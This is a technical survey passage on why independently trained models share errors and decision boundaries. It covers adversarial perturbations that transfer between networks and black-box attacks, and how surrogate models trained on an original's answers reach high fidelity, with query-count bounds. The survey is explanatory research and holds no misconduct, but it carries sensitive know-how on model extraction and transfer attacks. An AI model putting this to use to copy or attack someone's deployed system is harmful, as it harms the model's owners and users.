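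Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a better baseline. For each pair among 38 models, they estimated chance agreement from the wrong answers of the other 36, which accounts for wrong options that tempt many models. They also measured how similar two models' replies to unrelated, open-ended prompts were, based on how much the texts shrank when a file-compression program compressed them together. On all ten benchmarks, pairs with more similar replies shared more wrong answers. The average correlation was modest, at about 0.22 after controls for accuracy and similarity of meaning. So some of the overlap depends on which models are paired, not only on the questions.

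General difficulty, at least for people, does not fully explain why models' errors are correlated either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of the 1,000 items, 100 people had already given answers. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree, the correlation dropped to 0.060. However, items can be hard for language models without being hard for people. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated numerical quantities without answer options, so an attractive wrong option could not explain shared errors. Their average errors on each question still had a correlation of about 0.65 by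 measures that limit the influence of extreme values.

The order of the answer options can also produce shared errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models got right or wrong together more often than their overall skill explains. The largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on a single small model.

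### Shared developers, training data and distillation

Models from the same developer often share data, code and even weights, but this explains only part of the overlap. Kim and colleagues estimate that, on the Hugging Face leaderboard, a common developer adds 6.6 percentage points to the rate of identical wrong answers and a common base architecture adds another 7.6. Pairs of models with average accuracy but different developers and base architectures still give the same wrong answer to about 40% of the questions both get wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* compared classifiers that read 15 models' internal activations. Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both classifiers accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. For the numerical estimates, models from the same family were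 not distinguishably more alike than models from different families.

Goel and colleagues also compared a few models of similar accuracy that differ in developer, architecture or both. Mamba is an alternative to the transformer architecture. Base models are trained only to continue text, and instruction tuning then trains them to follow requests.

| Pair | Similarity of base models | Similarity after instruction tuning |
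|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 Mamba and Falcon3 transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Llama or Mistral transformer | 0.02–0.04 | 0.16–0.17 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Llama or Mistral transformer | 0.01–0.02 | 0.06–0.07 |

Similarity was higher after instruction tuning in every row, perhaps because developers use similar instruction data or because tuning makes models more confident. After tuning, the Falcon3 transformer was more than twice as similar to the Llama and Mistral models as the Falcon3 Mamba was. Architecture must account for much of that gap, unless the two Falcon3 models also had different training data. Goel and colleagues suggest that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning, but this comparison doesn't clearly support that.

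Some of these models may not be independent. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, which made up about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues know of no published connection between the two, but agreement this close suggests a common origin. Developers also train models on other models' answers, a practice called distillation, which makes the new model partly a surrogate. Comparing only models from different developers, as Goel and colleagues did, does not rule this out.

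The language-model results are therefore evidence against the view that chance determines most of the boundary, but they do not show whether shared errors come from the data or the learning method. Most of the models in these studies are transformers trained to predict overlapping collections of internet text, so either could be the cause. Separating the two would require an experiment like the one Meding and colleagues ran on images, which trained models from scratch on known data and changed one factor at a time.

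## How close the boundaries of independent models lie near the data

Two classifiers can give a photograph the same label even if one boundary passes close to it and the other lies far away, so agreement on labels does not show whether the boundaries are close together. To compare the boundaries, researchers gradually change a photograph and record where each classifier's label changes.

### The gap along a line

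Tramèr and colleagues made such measurements in 2017. They started at a test input x and moved in a straight line along a direction d of length one. The distance to the boundary of a model f along this line is

dist(f) = the smallest t > 0 at which f(x + t·d) differs from f(x),

and the gap between the boundaries of two models f and g is |dist(f) − dist(g)|. They used three kinds of direction: towards the nearest test input of another class, towards an adversarial perturbation of one of the models, and towards a random input that this model assigns to another class.

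For two linear classifiers whose weight vectors form an angle θ, the gap is s × tan θ, where s is the distance from the point where the shortest path from x to one boundary meets it to the place where the two boundaries cross. At an angle of 10 degrees, the gap is 0.18 if s is 1 and 1.8 if s is 10. A small gap therefore means that the boundaries are close together where the paths from the data reach them, but they may be farther apart elsewhere.

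Tramèr and colleagues compared a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a fully connected network on MNIST. For most pairs of models and directions, the two boundaries were closer to each other than either was to the data. The logistic regression's boundary, for example, was about 4 units from the data in the direction of another class, and the other models' boundaries were on average less than 1 unit from that boundary. Boundaries were closest in adversarial directions and furthest in random ones.

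For two fully connected networks, the average distance from the data to the boundary in the adversarial direction was 1.64, and the average gap between the two boundaries was 0.32, about a fifth as large. Tramèr and colleagues then replaced one network with an adversarially trained one, which had also learned from perturbed images with their correct labels. The gap rose to 0.63. The boundaries were still much closer to each other than to the data, so this early form of adversarial training had not moved the boundary far. The gaps were much larger only in directions computed from the support vector machine. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to the way their version combines separate classifiers for the ten digits.

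These results favour the view that the data determine the boundary, at least for a task as easy as MNIST. But the gap does not show which class each model switches to, and it is measured along only one line at a time.

### How many directions two networks share

Tramèr and colleagues also asked how many directions lead across one network's boundary within a fixed distance, and how many of these cross a second network's boundary too. They looked for directions at right angles to one another, so that none repeats another.

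Geometry limits how many there can be. Suppose that the boundary near x is flat and at distance t, and that perturbations have length L. A direction crosses the boundary only if the cosine of its angle to the shortest path is at least t/L. For directions at right angles to one another, the squares of these cosines add up to at most 1, so their number k satisfies

k ≤ (L/t)².

(The paper prints the ratio t/L inverted, but the lemma behind it is correct.) With L = 5, a boundary at distance 1.64 allows 9 directions and one at distance 0.75 allows 44. The number of directions found on one network therefore mostly reflects how close its boundary is, so the number that transfer is more informative.

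| Pair of MNIST networks | Directions found on one network | Directions that transferred | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 56% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 15% |

A single perturbation along the steepest direction transferred much more often, in 94% of cases for the fully connected pair and 69% for the convolutional pair. So the convolutional networks usually shared one vulnerable direction but few others.

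Paiton and colleagues object that the counts rest on a faulty procedure. After computing the directions, Tramèr and colleagues clipped pixel values to the allowed range, which changes the angles between the directions. When Paiton and colleagues repeated the procedure on 100 MNIST images, no two directions were still exactly at right angles. Most pixels in these images are black and cannot get darker, so only the brightening part of a perturbation remains there, and the directions probably overlap partly. The counts of 44.28 and 24.87 separate directions are therefore likely too high. Paiton and colleagues' own search, which keeps the directions at right angles and the pixels within range, found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of MNIST test images, although on different networks. The objection applies less to the contrast between the two rows of the table, because the same procedure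 produced both.

### Larger image models

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks*, tested five ImageNet networks: three ResNets of different depths, GoogLeNet and VGG-16, an older convolutional design. They perturbed 100 images that all five classified correctly. Perturbations generated from one network left the others classifying only 5% to 39% of the images correctly. Perturbations did not clearly transfer better between networks of the same family. ResNet-50 classified 17% of the images correctly under perturbations from VGG-16, and 18% and 21% under those from the two deeper ResNets.

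However, the networks rarely switched to the same wrong class. When Liu and colleagues perturbed images until one network gave a wrong label chosen in advance, another network gave that label in at most 4% of cases. The networks' boundaries around the correct class were in similar places, but the class on the other side often differed.

They also drew the boundaries around one photograph of an anemone fish, on a plane through the image. One axis is the direction in which VGG-16's score changes fastest, and the other is a random direction perpendicular to it. In all five networks, a small central area had the correct label, and the edges of these areas matched well. Further out, the labels differed even among the ResNets. VGG-16 also had a small hole inside its correct area that the others lacked. A perturbation that ends in this hole changes only VGG-16's answer, much like the perturbations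 Nakkiran found that affect only one network.

At the original images, the directions of fastest change for different networks were almost at right angles to one another, which seems to contradict these matching edges. If the networks were close to linear, as Goodfellow and colleagues had suggested, their boundaries would therefore run in unrelated directions. Liu and colleagues conclude that the linear explanation fails for ImageNet networks. The two findings are compatible because the direction of fastest change describes only the immediate surroundings of an image and turns sharply further out. The directions may also be weakly aligned. An ImageNet input typically has about 150,000 numbers, and the cosine between two unrelated directions in that many dimensions is usually below 0.01, so a cosine of 0.03 would be far above chance even though it looks like zero.

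The perturbations in these experiments were large, at about 23 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, warn that a large perturbation can damage an image's content enough to lower every model's accuracy, even if the models share no direction. They mention 16/255 as a common size that carries this risk and prefer 4/255. Liu and colleagues compared their perturbations with random noise, which changed the networks' answers much less often, so the direction must matter to some extent. The warning also applies to the directions counted on MNIST, where a perturbation of length 5 changes a typical pixel by about 18% of its range. It applies less to the gaps along a line, because each measurement stops as soon as the answer changes.

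### Planes through three images

Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, compared networks across planes instead of along single lines. They drew each plane through three random training images from CIFAR-10, so every point on it is an image that mixes the three with different weights. They then had two networks label 2,500 points spread over the part of the plane around the images. The reproducibility score is the share of points that get the same label from both networks, averaged over 500 such planes. It is the agreement from the first section, measured on inputs from these planes. They chose planes through real images because the boundaries have little structure far from the data.

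The table gives the scores for networks that differ only in their random seed. The optimisers are Adam, SGD (stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small batch of examples) and SGD with SAM, a method that favours solutions insensitive to small changes in the weights. MLP-Mixer is a network that processes image patches using only fully connected layers.

| Architecture | Adam | SGD | SGD with SAM | Test accuracy with SGD |
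|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 79.8% | 83.7% | 87.2% | 95.3% |
| VGG-19 | 81.2% | 80.9% | 84.2% | 93.1% |
| Vision transformer | 69.6% | 75.1% | 75.2% | 75.5% |
| MLP-Mixer | 67.8% | 66.5% | 68.1% | 82.0% |

Two ResNet-18s with 95.3% accuracy must agree on at least 90.6% of test images, but they agreed on only 83.7% of the points on the planes. Their boundaries therefore differ more between images than their predictions on the images suggest. This disagreement is a sign of underspecification close to the data, since most of these points are mixtures of real images.

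Accuracy explains only part of the difference between architectures. Less accurate networks have more room to disagree, but MLP-Mixer was more accurate than the vision transformer and still had a clearly lower score. SAM raised the score of ResNet-18 by 3.5 points but its accuracy by only 0.4. This fits Crawford and colleagues' finding that a similar method reduces the share of perturbations that exploit quirks of a single network.

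Somepalli and colleagues then compared networks of different architectures. The convolutional networks all had similar decision regions, with or without the shortcuts between layers that distinguish a ResNet from a VGG. The regions of the vision transformer, MLP-Mixer and the fully connected network differed from those of the convolutional networks and from one another. On one plane through images of an aeroplane, a frog and a bird, the vision transformer and MLP-Mixer produced an "automobile" region in every run, and no convolutional network did. All the networks had the same training images, so the architecture must have produced this region. The evidence here clearly favours the view that the learning method determines part of the boundary.

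A change in the training data had a smaller effect. Mixup trains a network on blends of two images, which lie on the kind of plane that the score covers. A ResNet-18 trained with mixup still agreed with one trained without it on 77.4% of points.

The score is estimated from a sample of planes, so small differences mean little. In *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022) found that the score's standard deviation on two ImageNet networks was 4.5 points with ten planes and 1.5 points with a hundred. With 500 planes, the 0.3-point difference between Adam and SGD for VGG-19 is probably noise, but the differences between families are far too large to be noise.

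### Width and broken-up boundaries

Wider convolutional networks had higher reproducibility scores, which agrees with Vyas and colleagues' finding that wide networks approach a common function. But the scores do not rise steadily with width. Somepalli and colleagues trained ResNet-18s of different widths on CIFAR-10 after giving 20% of the training images random wrong labels. They measured width by k, which is 64 in the standard network.

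At k = 4, the network was too small to fit the wrong labels, and its boundaries were smooth. At about k = 10, called the interpolation threshold, it was barely large enough to fit most of the training images, including mislabelled ones. The test error peaked there, and the regions on the planes broke up into many small pieces. Somepalli and colleagues counted the connected regions on 1,000 planes and found that their number peaked sharply near the threshold. The reproducibility score dropped at the same point because the regions broke up differently with each seed. At k = 64, the boundaries were again smooth and similar across runs, although the network now fitted almost all of the wrong labels.

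Two measurements suggest that the small pieces are more than the pockets a network needs around mislabelled images. Wider networks fitted the wrong labels with fewer pieces, and the distance from mislabelled images to the boundary grew with width while the test error fell. A mislabelled image lay just inside a region with its wrong label at the threshold, but in the middle of one in the standard network.

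Changing the training sample while keeping the starting weights fixed gave a similar curve. Umar and Laio likewise found that internal representations are least alike near the threshold. Widening the network made the boundaries unstable and then stable again on the same images, which is hard to explain if the data alone determine the boundary. A network at the threshold has barely enough capacity to fit the examples, and how it fits them depends on small accidents. A much wider network can fit them in many ways, and training evidently tends to produce a smooth fit.

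### Similar shape and similar location

Paiton and colleagues measured how far the boundary lies from the data and how strongly it curves. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the nearest point on the boundary, then for the nearest point in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for 50 directions. The boundary was close in all of them. A perturbation of length 0.25 changes a typical pixel by about 1/255 of its range. It reduced the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 95.3% to 1.9% in the nearest direction and to 10.5% in the tenth. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept an accuracy of 79.9% in the nearest direction and 90.8% in the tenth.

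Replacing the ResNet-50 with a much larger WideResNet-70-16 barely changed the distances to the boundary under ordinary training. Under adversarial training, the larger network's boundary was somewhat further from the data, but this difference was much smaller than the one between ordinary and adversarial training. Adversarial training also made the boundary flatter in both architectures, but it increased the variety of neighbouring classes around only eight of the ten classes for the ResNet-50 and six for the larger network.

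The comparison is somewhat uneven because adversarial training is designed to push the boundary away from the data, whereas the two architectures are both convolutional networks with shortcuts. Paiton and colleagues used only one seed for each CIFAR-10 network. They justify this with MNIST networks trained from five seeds, where the distances varied less between seeds than between images.

Two networks' boundaries can be equally far from an image and equally curved without coinciding. For example, if the image is at the origin of a plane, one network's boundary could be a vertical line one unit to its right, and the other's a horizontal line one unit above it. Both boundaries are flat and one unit away, but moving the image to the right, however far, can cross only the vertical one. Paiton and colleagues measured each network separately, so their results concern the boundaries' shape. Finding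 out whether two boundaries share a location requires testing the same change to an image on both networks.

Hwang and colleagues measured transfer rates between pairs of networks, using 69 ImageNet networks with accuracies between 79% and 83%. For each pair, they perturbed images by at most 8/255 per pixel using one network and tested them on the other, then repeated this in the other direction. They counted only images that both networks had classified correctly. They report averages of the logarithm of the transfer rate, which are converted back to percentages below.

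| What differs between the networks | ResNet-50 | ViT-S (a vision transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 69% | 67% |
| Optimiser settings, e.g. the step size | 57% | 68% |
| Training regime, e.g. image alterations or type of supervision | 26% | 31% |
| Architecture (all 69 networks) | 15% | 15% |

Architecture seems to matter more than training here, contrary to what Paiton and colleagues found. But the 69 networks differ in seeds, settings and partly in training regimes, so the 15% can't be attributed to architecture alone. The choice of networks explains much of the remaining conflict. Hwang and colleagues compared convolutional networks, transformers and other designs under mostly ordinary training, while Paiton and colleagues compared two related designs under two very different kinds of training. The studies also measured different properties. A ResNet and a transformer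 may both have a boundary close to every image, but in different directions.

Among 13 architectural components, the basic type (convolutional network, transformer or MLP-Mixer) was the best predictor of transfer. The design of the first layer, which determines how the network divides up the image, mattered about as much as other basic components such as the activation function. *The Triangle of Similarity* (2026) found the same division in internal representations, with transformers forming one close group and convolutional networks a looser one, even on images unlike the training data. However, some of the transformers it compared are not independent. For example, LLaVA contains the image encoder of CLIP, which was also in the comparison.

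In the first row of the table, two copies of the same architecture that differed only in their starting weights did not share about a third of these perturbations. This fraction cannot be converted into a distance, because the perturbations came from an imperfect search and often overshot the boundary. It does show that chance has an effect even when the data, architecture and training procedure are fixed.

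### The same boundary from different internal representations

Two networks can have exactly the same boundary and still work differently inside. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, prove what this implies for perturbations. Write a network's score as w·φ(x), where φ(x) is the list of H numbers in its last hidden layer and w holds the final weights. Now build a second network by transforming the hidden numbers with any invertible matrix Q and correcting the final weights to match:

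φ′(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w′ = Qᵀw.

The two changes cancel, so w′·φ′(x) = w·φ(x) for every input x. Every input perturbation therefore has the same effect on both networks' outputs and transfers between them.

By contrast, a change δ to the hidden numbers moves the first network's score by w·δ and the second's by w·(Qδ), which are generally unequal. For example, suppose there are two hidden numbers and Q swaps them. If the first network uses only the first number, the second network uses only the second. Adding 1 to the first number in both networks then raises the first network's score and leaves the second's unchanged.

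If Q is a random rotation, the effect on the second network averages zero. Its typical size is √(2/(πH)) of the greatest possible effect on the first network, where H is the number of hidden units. For H = 512, this is about 3.5%, and the effect has the wrong sign half the time.

Gupta and colleagues studied ten ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, each about 95% accurate. They looked for a single perturbation that would make a network assign 20 images of one class to another chosen class. Perturbations of the images worked almost as well on networks not used in the search, but perturbations of a hidden layer mostly failed on other networks. The first layer was a partial exception, perhaps because the networks' representations have not diverged much at that stage.

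The hidden-layer result agrees well with the theorem. The input result is weaker evidence that the networks share a boundary near the data, because the smallest perturbation allowed was 0.25 per pixel. If pixels range from 0 to 1, a change of that size is enough to draw visible features of the chosen class onto an image, and any competent classifier might respond to them.

### Models trained to resist perturbations

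Adversarial training rules out boundaries that pass very close to the training images. If this leaves fewer possible boundaries, adversarially trained networks should resemble one another more than ordinary ones do. In 2022, Jones and colleagues claimed that adversarially trained networks learn much the same representations whatever their architecture or starting weights.

*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) gives some support to the idea that independent models have similar boundaries near the data. It compares networks' invariances, which are changes to an image that leave a network's internal representation nearly the same. On CIFAR-10, ordinary ResNets of different depths shared many invariances with each other. After adversarial training, ResNets and VGG networks also shared many invariances.

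Perturbation experiments support the same conclusion. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) used four small networks to perturb 2,000 ImageNet images, then tested eight larger networks on them. Each network had an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The table gives the tested networks' average accuracy on the perturbed images.

| Source of the perturbations | Ordinary networks tested | Adversarially trained networks tested |
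|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained networks | 26.6% | 13.2% |

The figures are best compared within a column, where the tested networks are the same. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unperturbed images too, so comparing 13.2% with 32.9% would be misleading. Perturbations from adversarially trained networks reduced accuracy by a further 6 points on ordinary networks and by a further 35 points on adversarially trained ones. At a size of 16/255, these perturbations may have damaged the images in a general way, as Wang and colleagues warn. But general damage should have harmed the ordinary networks just as much, so some of the extra 35 points probably comes from directions that adversarially trained networks share. Wang and colleagues also found that two adversarially trained networks with different architectures can share more perturbations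 than an ordinary and an adversarially trained network with the same architecture.

*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) compares networks trained against perturbations of increasing size. On ImageNet, the networks' internal representations became more alike by four measures as this size grew, but the networks agreed less on the labels of ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, even the similarity of representations did not rise consistently.

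A further experiment by Klabunde and colleagues suggests that lower accuracy does not fully explain the drop in agreement. They took the most strongly trained ImageNet networks and replaced the last layer of each with a new one trained on the unchanged representations. The new versions were less accurate than the originals but agreed with one another more, and mostly more than ordinary networks did. Much of the disagreement must therefore have come from the original last layers, which divided similar representations in different places. Klabunde and colleagues suspect that the last layer settles too late in training to reach the same solution in every network.

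They also tested the networks on artificial images. To make each one, they chose a target photograph and altered a photograph of another class until one network represented it almost the same way as the target. The altered image contains the target's features that this network uses, but lacks many of the features that accompany them in real photographs. With stronger adversarial training, the networks agreed more on these images. The networks apparently came to rely on more similar features, even as their labels for ordinary photographs diverged.

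## Why training on a model's answers gives a working surrogate

Independently trained models never have access to each other's outputs, but a surrogate learns from the original's. Someone who trains a surrogate first chooses a set of inputs, runs the original on each of them and records its answers. A new model, usually with random starting weights, then learns to reproduce these answers. If they are soft labels, training typically lowers the cross-entropy

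−Σₖ pₖ(x) ln qₖ(x), averaged over the query set,

where pₖ(x) is the original's probability for class k and qₖ(x) is the surrogate's. For each input, this is smallest when both models give the same probabilities. The last step is to run both models on inputs outside the query set and count how often their labels match. The queries themselves can't serve for this test, because a large enough network could simply memorise the answers.

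### The original as the labelling rule

Training a surrogate is ordinary supervised learning, except that the original model supplies the labels instead of people. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) defines a surrogate's error as the probability that it disagrees with the original on an input drawn from a stated distribution. This error is one minus the surrogate's fidelity. Standard results on how many examples a learner needs therefore also apply to how many queries a surrogate needs.

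The simplest of these results assumes a finite class H of candidate functions, one of which matches the original everywhere. Draw n queries independently from a distribution Q and choose any candidate that fits all n answers. Call a candidate bad if it disagrees with the original on more than a share ε of inputs from Q. A bad candidate fits one random query with probability below 1 − ε, and all n with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most |H| bad candidates, so the chance that any of them fits all the answers is at most |H|e^(−εn). This is no more than δ if

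n ≥ (1/ε) × (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

Course notes from the University of Illinois (*Lecture 24*, 2025) and IISc (*Lecture-09*) prove this bound. The Illinois notes apply the theory to rules that output "yes" if at least one condition on a list holds. If each input has 20 yes-or-no features, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, such rules, because each feature can appear on the list as it is, in negated form or not at all. For 95% fidelity with 99% certainty, the bound is 20 × (21.97 + 4.61), or 532 queries, although there are over a million possible inputs. The number is small because each random query eliminates, on average, more than 5% of the remaining bad rules.

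The guarantee covers only new inputs from Q. The IISc notes list among the theory's assumptions that training and test inputs come from the same distribution. If one of the 20 features is "no" in every input that Q produces, no query can reveal whether "yes" for that feature is on the original's list. A surrogate may then match the original on all of Q and still disagree with it when that feature is "yes".

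The bound also requires a candidate that matches the original perfectly. Without one, ε² replaces ε in the formula, and the example needs about 5,450 queries. That many queries guarantee only that each candidate's fidelity on the queries is within five percentage points of its fidelity on Q. All the candidates may still have low fidelity on Q.

For neural networks, this bound is too loose to be useful. A network with 407,000 weights of 32 bits each has about 2 to the power of 13 million possible settings, so the bound for the same 95% fidelity is about 180 million queries, far more than real surrogates need. The bound is derived for random queries that each return a single label, and it has to hold even for the worst candidate that fits the answers. In practice, an answer may contain more information than a label, the queries may cover the relevant inputs well, and the surrogate's inductive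 bias may favour functions like the original.

Well-chosen queries can greatly reduce the number needed when the original has a simple form. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a boundary that is a single point on a line. Halving the remaining interval with each query locates the point to within a thousandth of the line in ten queries, whereas random queries would take about a thousand. For functions that depend on only k of d input bits, Boix-Adserà compares learning from noisy random data with learning from freely chosen queries. The random data probably requires around dᵏ steps, while the number of chosen queries grows only as k log d + 2ᵏ log(1/δ). With d = 100 and k = 5, that is ten billion steps compared with a few hundred queries.

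### What a single answer contains

For ten classes, a soft label contains ten probabilities, while a top label contains at most 3.3 bits of information. If the original is a linear model with two classes, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities equals the score w·x + b. Each soft label therefore gives an exact equation for the weights w and the bias b, whereas a top label gives only the sign of the score. With d input numbers, soft labels for d + 1 suitable queries determine the boundary everywhere, including far from those queries.

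Deep networks often give one class nearly all the probability, so the other classes hardly affect the surrogate's training. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) deals with this by dividing all scores by a temperature T before the softmax. Scores of 10, 5 and 0 normally become probabilities of 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005. At a temperature of 20 they become 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25, so the gap between the second and third classes now affects training. The surrogate trains at the same temperature and afterwards runs at T = 1. At very high temperatures, the method amounts to matching the original's scores by least squares, after subtracting each model's average score for the input.

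"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" describes an original network with two hidden layers of 1,200 units, trained on all 60,000 MNIST training digits, that made 67 errors on the 10,000 test digits. A smaller network, the surrogate, made 146 errors when trained only on the true labels, but 74 when it also had to match the original's soft labels. With every 3 removed from the query set, the surrogate made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test set, so it recognised 86.8% of the threes without having trained on any.

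Most of the remaining errors occurred because the surrogate's bias for 3, a constant the network adds to that class's score, was much too low. It was low because 3 was almost never the likely answer in training. When Hinton and colleagues raised the bias by 3.5, errors on threes fell to 14, so 98.6% of threes were classified correctly. Total errors fell to 109, although errors on the other digits rose from 73 to 95. They chose 3.5 because it gave the best result on the test set, so the 98.6% is somewhat inflated, unlike the 86.8% measured before the adjustment.

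An informal reproduction, cybertronai's *MNIST distillation with omitted digit “3”*, avoided tuning on the test set. It raised the bias until the surrogate's average probability for 3 on a sample of training images equalled the known share of threes, about 10%. In its single run, accuracy on threes rose from 91.9% to 97.8%, compared with 97.4% for the original. The correction still used unlabelled images that included threes, and it required knowing how common threes were.

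The surrogate could learn about 3s because the original had seen them. The original gives a higher probability of 3 to an 8 or a 5 that looks a little like one, so its answers about other digits contain information about 3s. Hinton and colleagues also trained a surrogate using only 7s and 8s as queries. Its error over all ten digits was 47.3%, compared with about 80% for a model that could answer only 7 or 8. The error fell to 13.2% after they lowered the surrogate's biases for 7 and 8, again by the amount that worked best on the test set.

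Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, measured when soft labels help most. They trained originals on a full dataset, then trained networks of the same architecture on part of it, using either the true labels or the original's soft labels. A third method, label smoothing, moves a little of the true label's probability evenly to the other classes. The table gives test accuracy with true labels on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and the gain in percentage points from each of the other two methods.

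| Share of training images | True labels | Gain from label smoothing | Gain from the original's soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4% | 0.5 | 9.8 |
| 10% | 35.4% | 0.4 | 25.5 |
| 40% | 65.7% | 0.6 | 8.8 |
| 100% | 74.4% | 0.5 | 2.1 |

Softness alone therefore explains almost none of the gain. The surrogate benefits from the original's information about which classes resemble each other, and the gain shrank when top labels replaced the soft labels. The original had also learned from images that the surrogate lacked, so its answers passed on some information from those images.

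In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, by contrast, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) found that surrogates did about equally well with soft labels, top labels and true labels. They tested this on CIFAR-10 and on MNLI, a language task about the relation between two sentences. Temperature may explain part of the conflict, because Lanzillotta and colleagues tuned it for each dataset and their gains shrank at low temperatures. Their gain also peaked at about 10 points on CIFAR-10, compared with about 25 on CIFAR-100. With only ten classes, a surrogate has less to learn from the resemblances between them.

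A large query set can make up for answers that give only the top label. In *Distilling Double Descent*, Cotter, Menon and colleagues (2021) trained very large originals and used them to label new images for smaller surrogates. On ImageNet, the original learned from about 256,000 images and the surrogates from a million others. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the surrogates had seven times as many images as the original. On both datasets, small surrogates were more accurate than networks of the same size trained on the original's data, even when they received only top labels, though soft labels were better still. On CIFAR-10, where the surrogates had only twice as many images as the original, they lost this advantage.

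### What the surrogate's training method adds

Jagielski and colleagues kept the answers fixed and changed how the surrogate learned from them. Their originals reached 95.75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 97.36% on SVHN. One surrogate trained only on images with answers from the original. Another used MixMatch to train on the remaining images as well. MixMatch predicts labels for those images and trains on altered copies of them, on the assumption that a small alteration doesn't change the class. Each table cell gives accuracy, then fidelity, in percent.

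| Dataset | Training | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain | 53.35 / 53.61 | 73.47 / 73.96 | 86.51 / 87.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | MixMatch | 87.98 / 88.79 | 90.63 / 91.39 | 93.29 / 93.99 |
| SVHN | Plain | 79.25 / 79.48 | 89.47 / 89.87 | 94.25 / 94.71 |
| SVHN | MixMatch | 95.82 / 96.38 | 96.87 / 97.45 | 97.07 / 97.61 |

With 250 queries on CIFAR-10, or about 25 per class, fidelity rose by 35 points without any more answers from the original. The unlabelled images contain no information about this particular original, but they show where images lie in the input space. MixMatch's assumption discourages boundaries that separate an image from its altered copies, which raises fidelity because the original's boundary mostly avoids separating them too. The gain therefore comes from the surrogate's side, partly from inductive bias and partly from tens of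 thousands of extra images.

The details of training seem to affect a surrogate's accuracy even without unlabelled images. Shafran and colleagues trained a surrogate on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, or 5,000 queries, and it reached 79.2% accuracy. Jagielski and colleagues' plain surrogate reached 86.5% with 4,000 queries, even though both originals were about 95.5% accurate.

### Whether the surrogate learns the original or the task

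In every cell of the table above, accuracy and fidelity are less than one point apart. They could hardly be otherwise, because the two figures can differ only through the original's mistakes:

|fidelity − accuracy| ≤ error rate of the original.

On CIFAR-10, the surrogate's accuracy and fidelity can differ by at most 4.25 points, so they had to rise together whether the surrogate was learning to copy this particular original or just learning to classify the images correctly.

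The images that the original mislabels are more informative. On these images, fidelity exceeds accuracy if the surrogate repeats the wrong label more often than it gives the right one. For MixMatch with 250 queries, the difference is 0.81 points, or about a fifth of the original's error rate. That is some evidence of imitation, but independently trained networks also repeat many of each other's mistakes.

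The choice of queries makes the two possibilities even harder to tell apart. Jagielski and colleagues queried the original on its own training images. A modern network usually fits nearly all of its training images, so its top labels for them are almost the same as the true labels. A surrogate trained on those top labels is therefore nearly the same as an ordinary second network trained on the true labels.

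Their ImageNet experiment includes a better control. The original had learned from a billion Instagram photographs, and the surrogates trained on ImageNet images with either its answers or human labels. On a looser measure of fidelity that counts the five highest-scoring classes, surrogates trained on human labels, which require no queries to the original, agreed with it almost as much as those trained on its answers. With all the images, a 50-layer surrogate had 94.64% fidelity when trained on the original's answers and 93.93% when trained on human labels. For a 200-layer surrogate, the figures were 96.24% and 95.11%.

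A surrogate can even be much more accurate than its original. Lanzillotta and colleagues took networks pretrained on a large image collection and retrained only the last layer to recognise car models. The original was 55.0% accurate on new photographs, but a surrogate trained on its answers reached 73.8%. By the bound in the first section, the two can agree on at most 81% of those photographs. The surrogate probably did better because the queries were the training photographs, on which the original's answers were much more accurate than on new ones, so the surrogate mostly learned the task.

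Other results from the same study suggest that surrogates do acquire something specific to the original. On CIFAR-10, surrogates trained from different seeds on the same original's answers had internal representations more similar to one another than those of networks trained on the same images with true labels. Across datasets and dataset sizes, larger gains in accuracy went with larger gains in fidelity. But for language models, the surrogate's representations were often less like the original's than those of a model trained on the text itself.

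### Queries unrelated to the task

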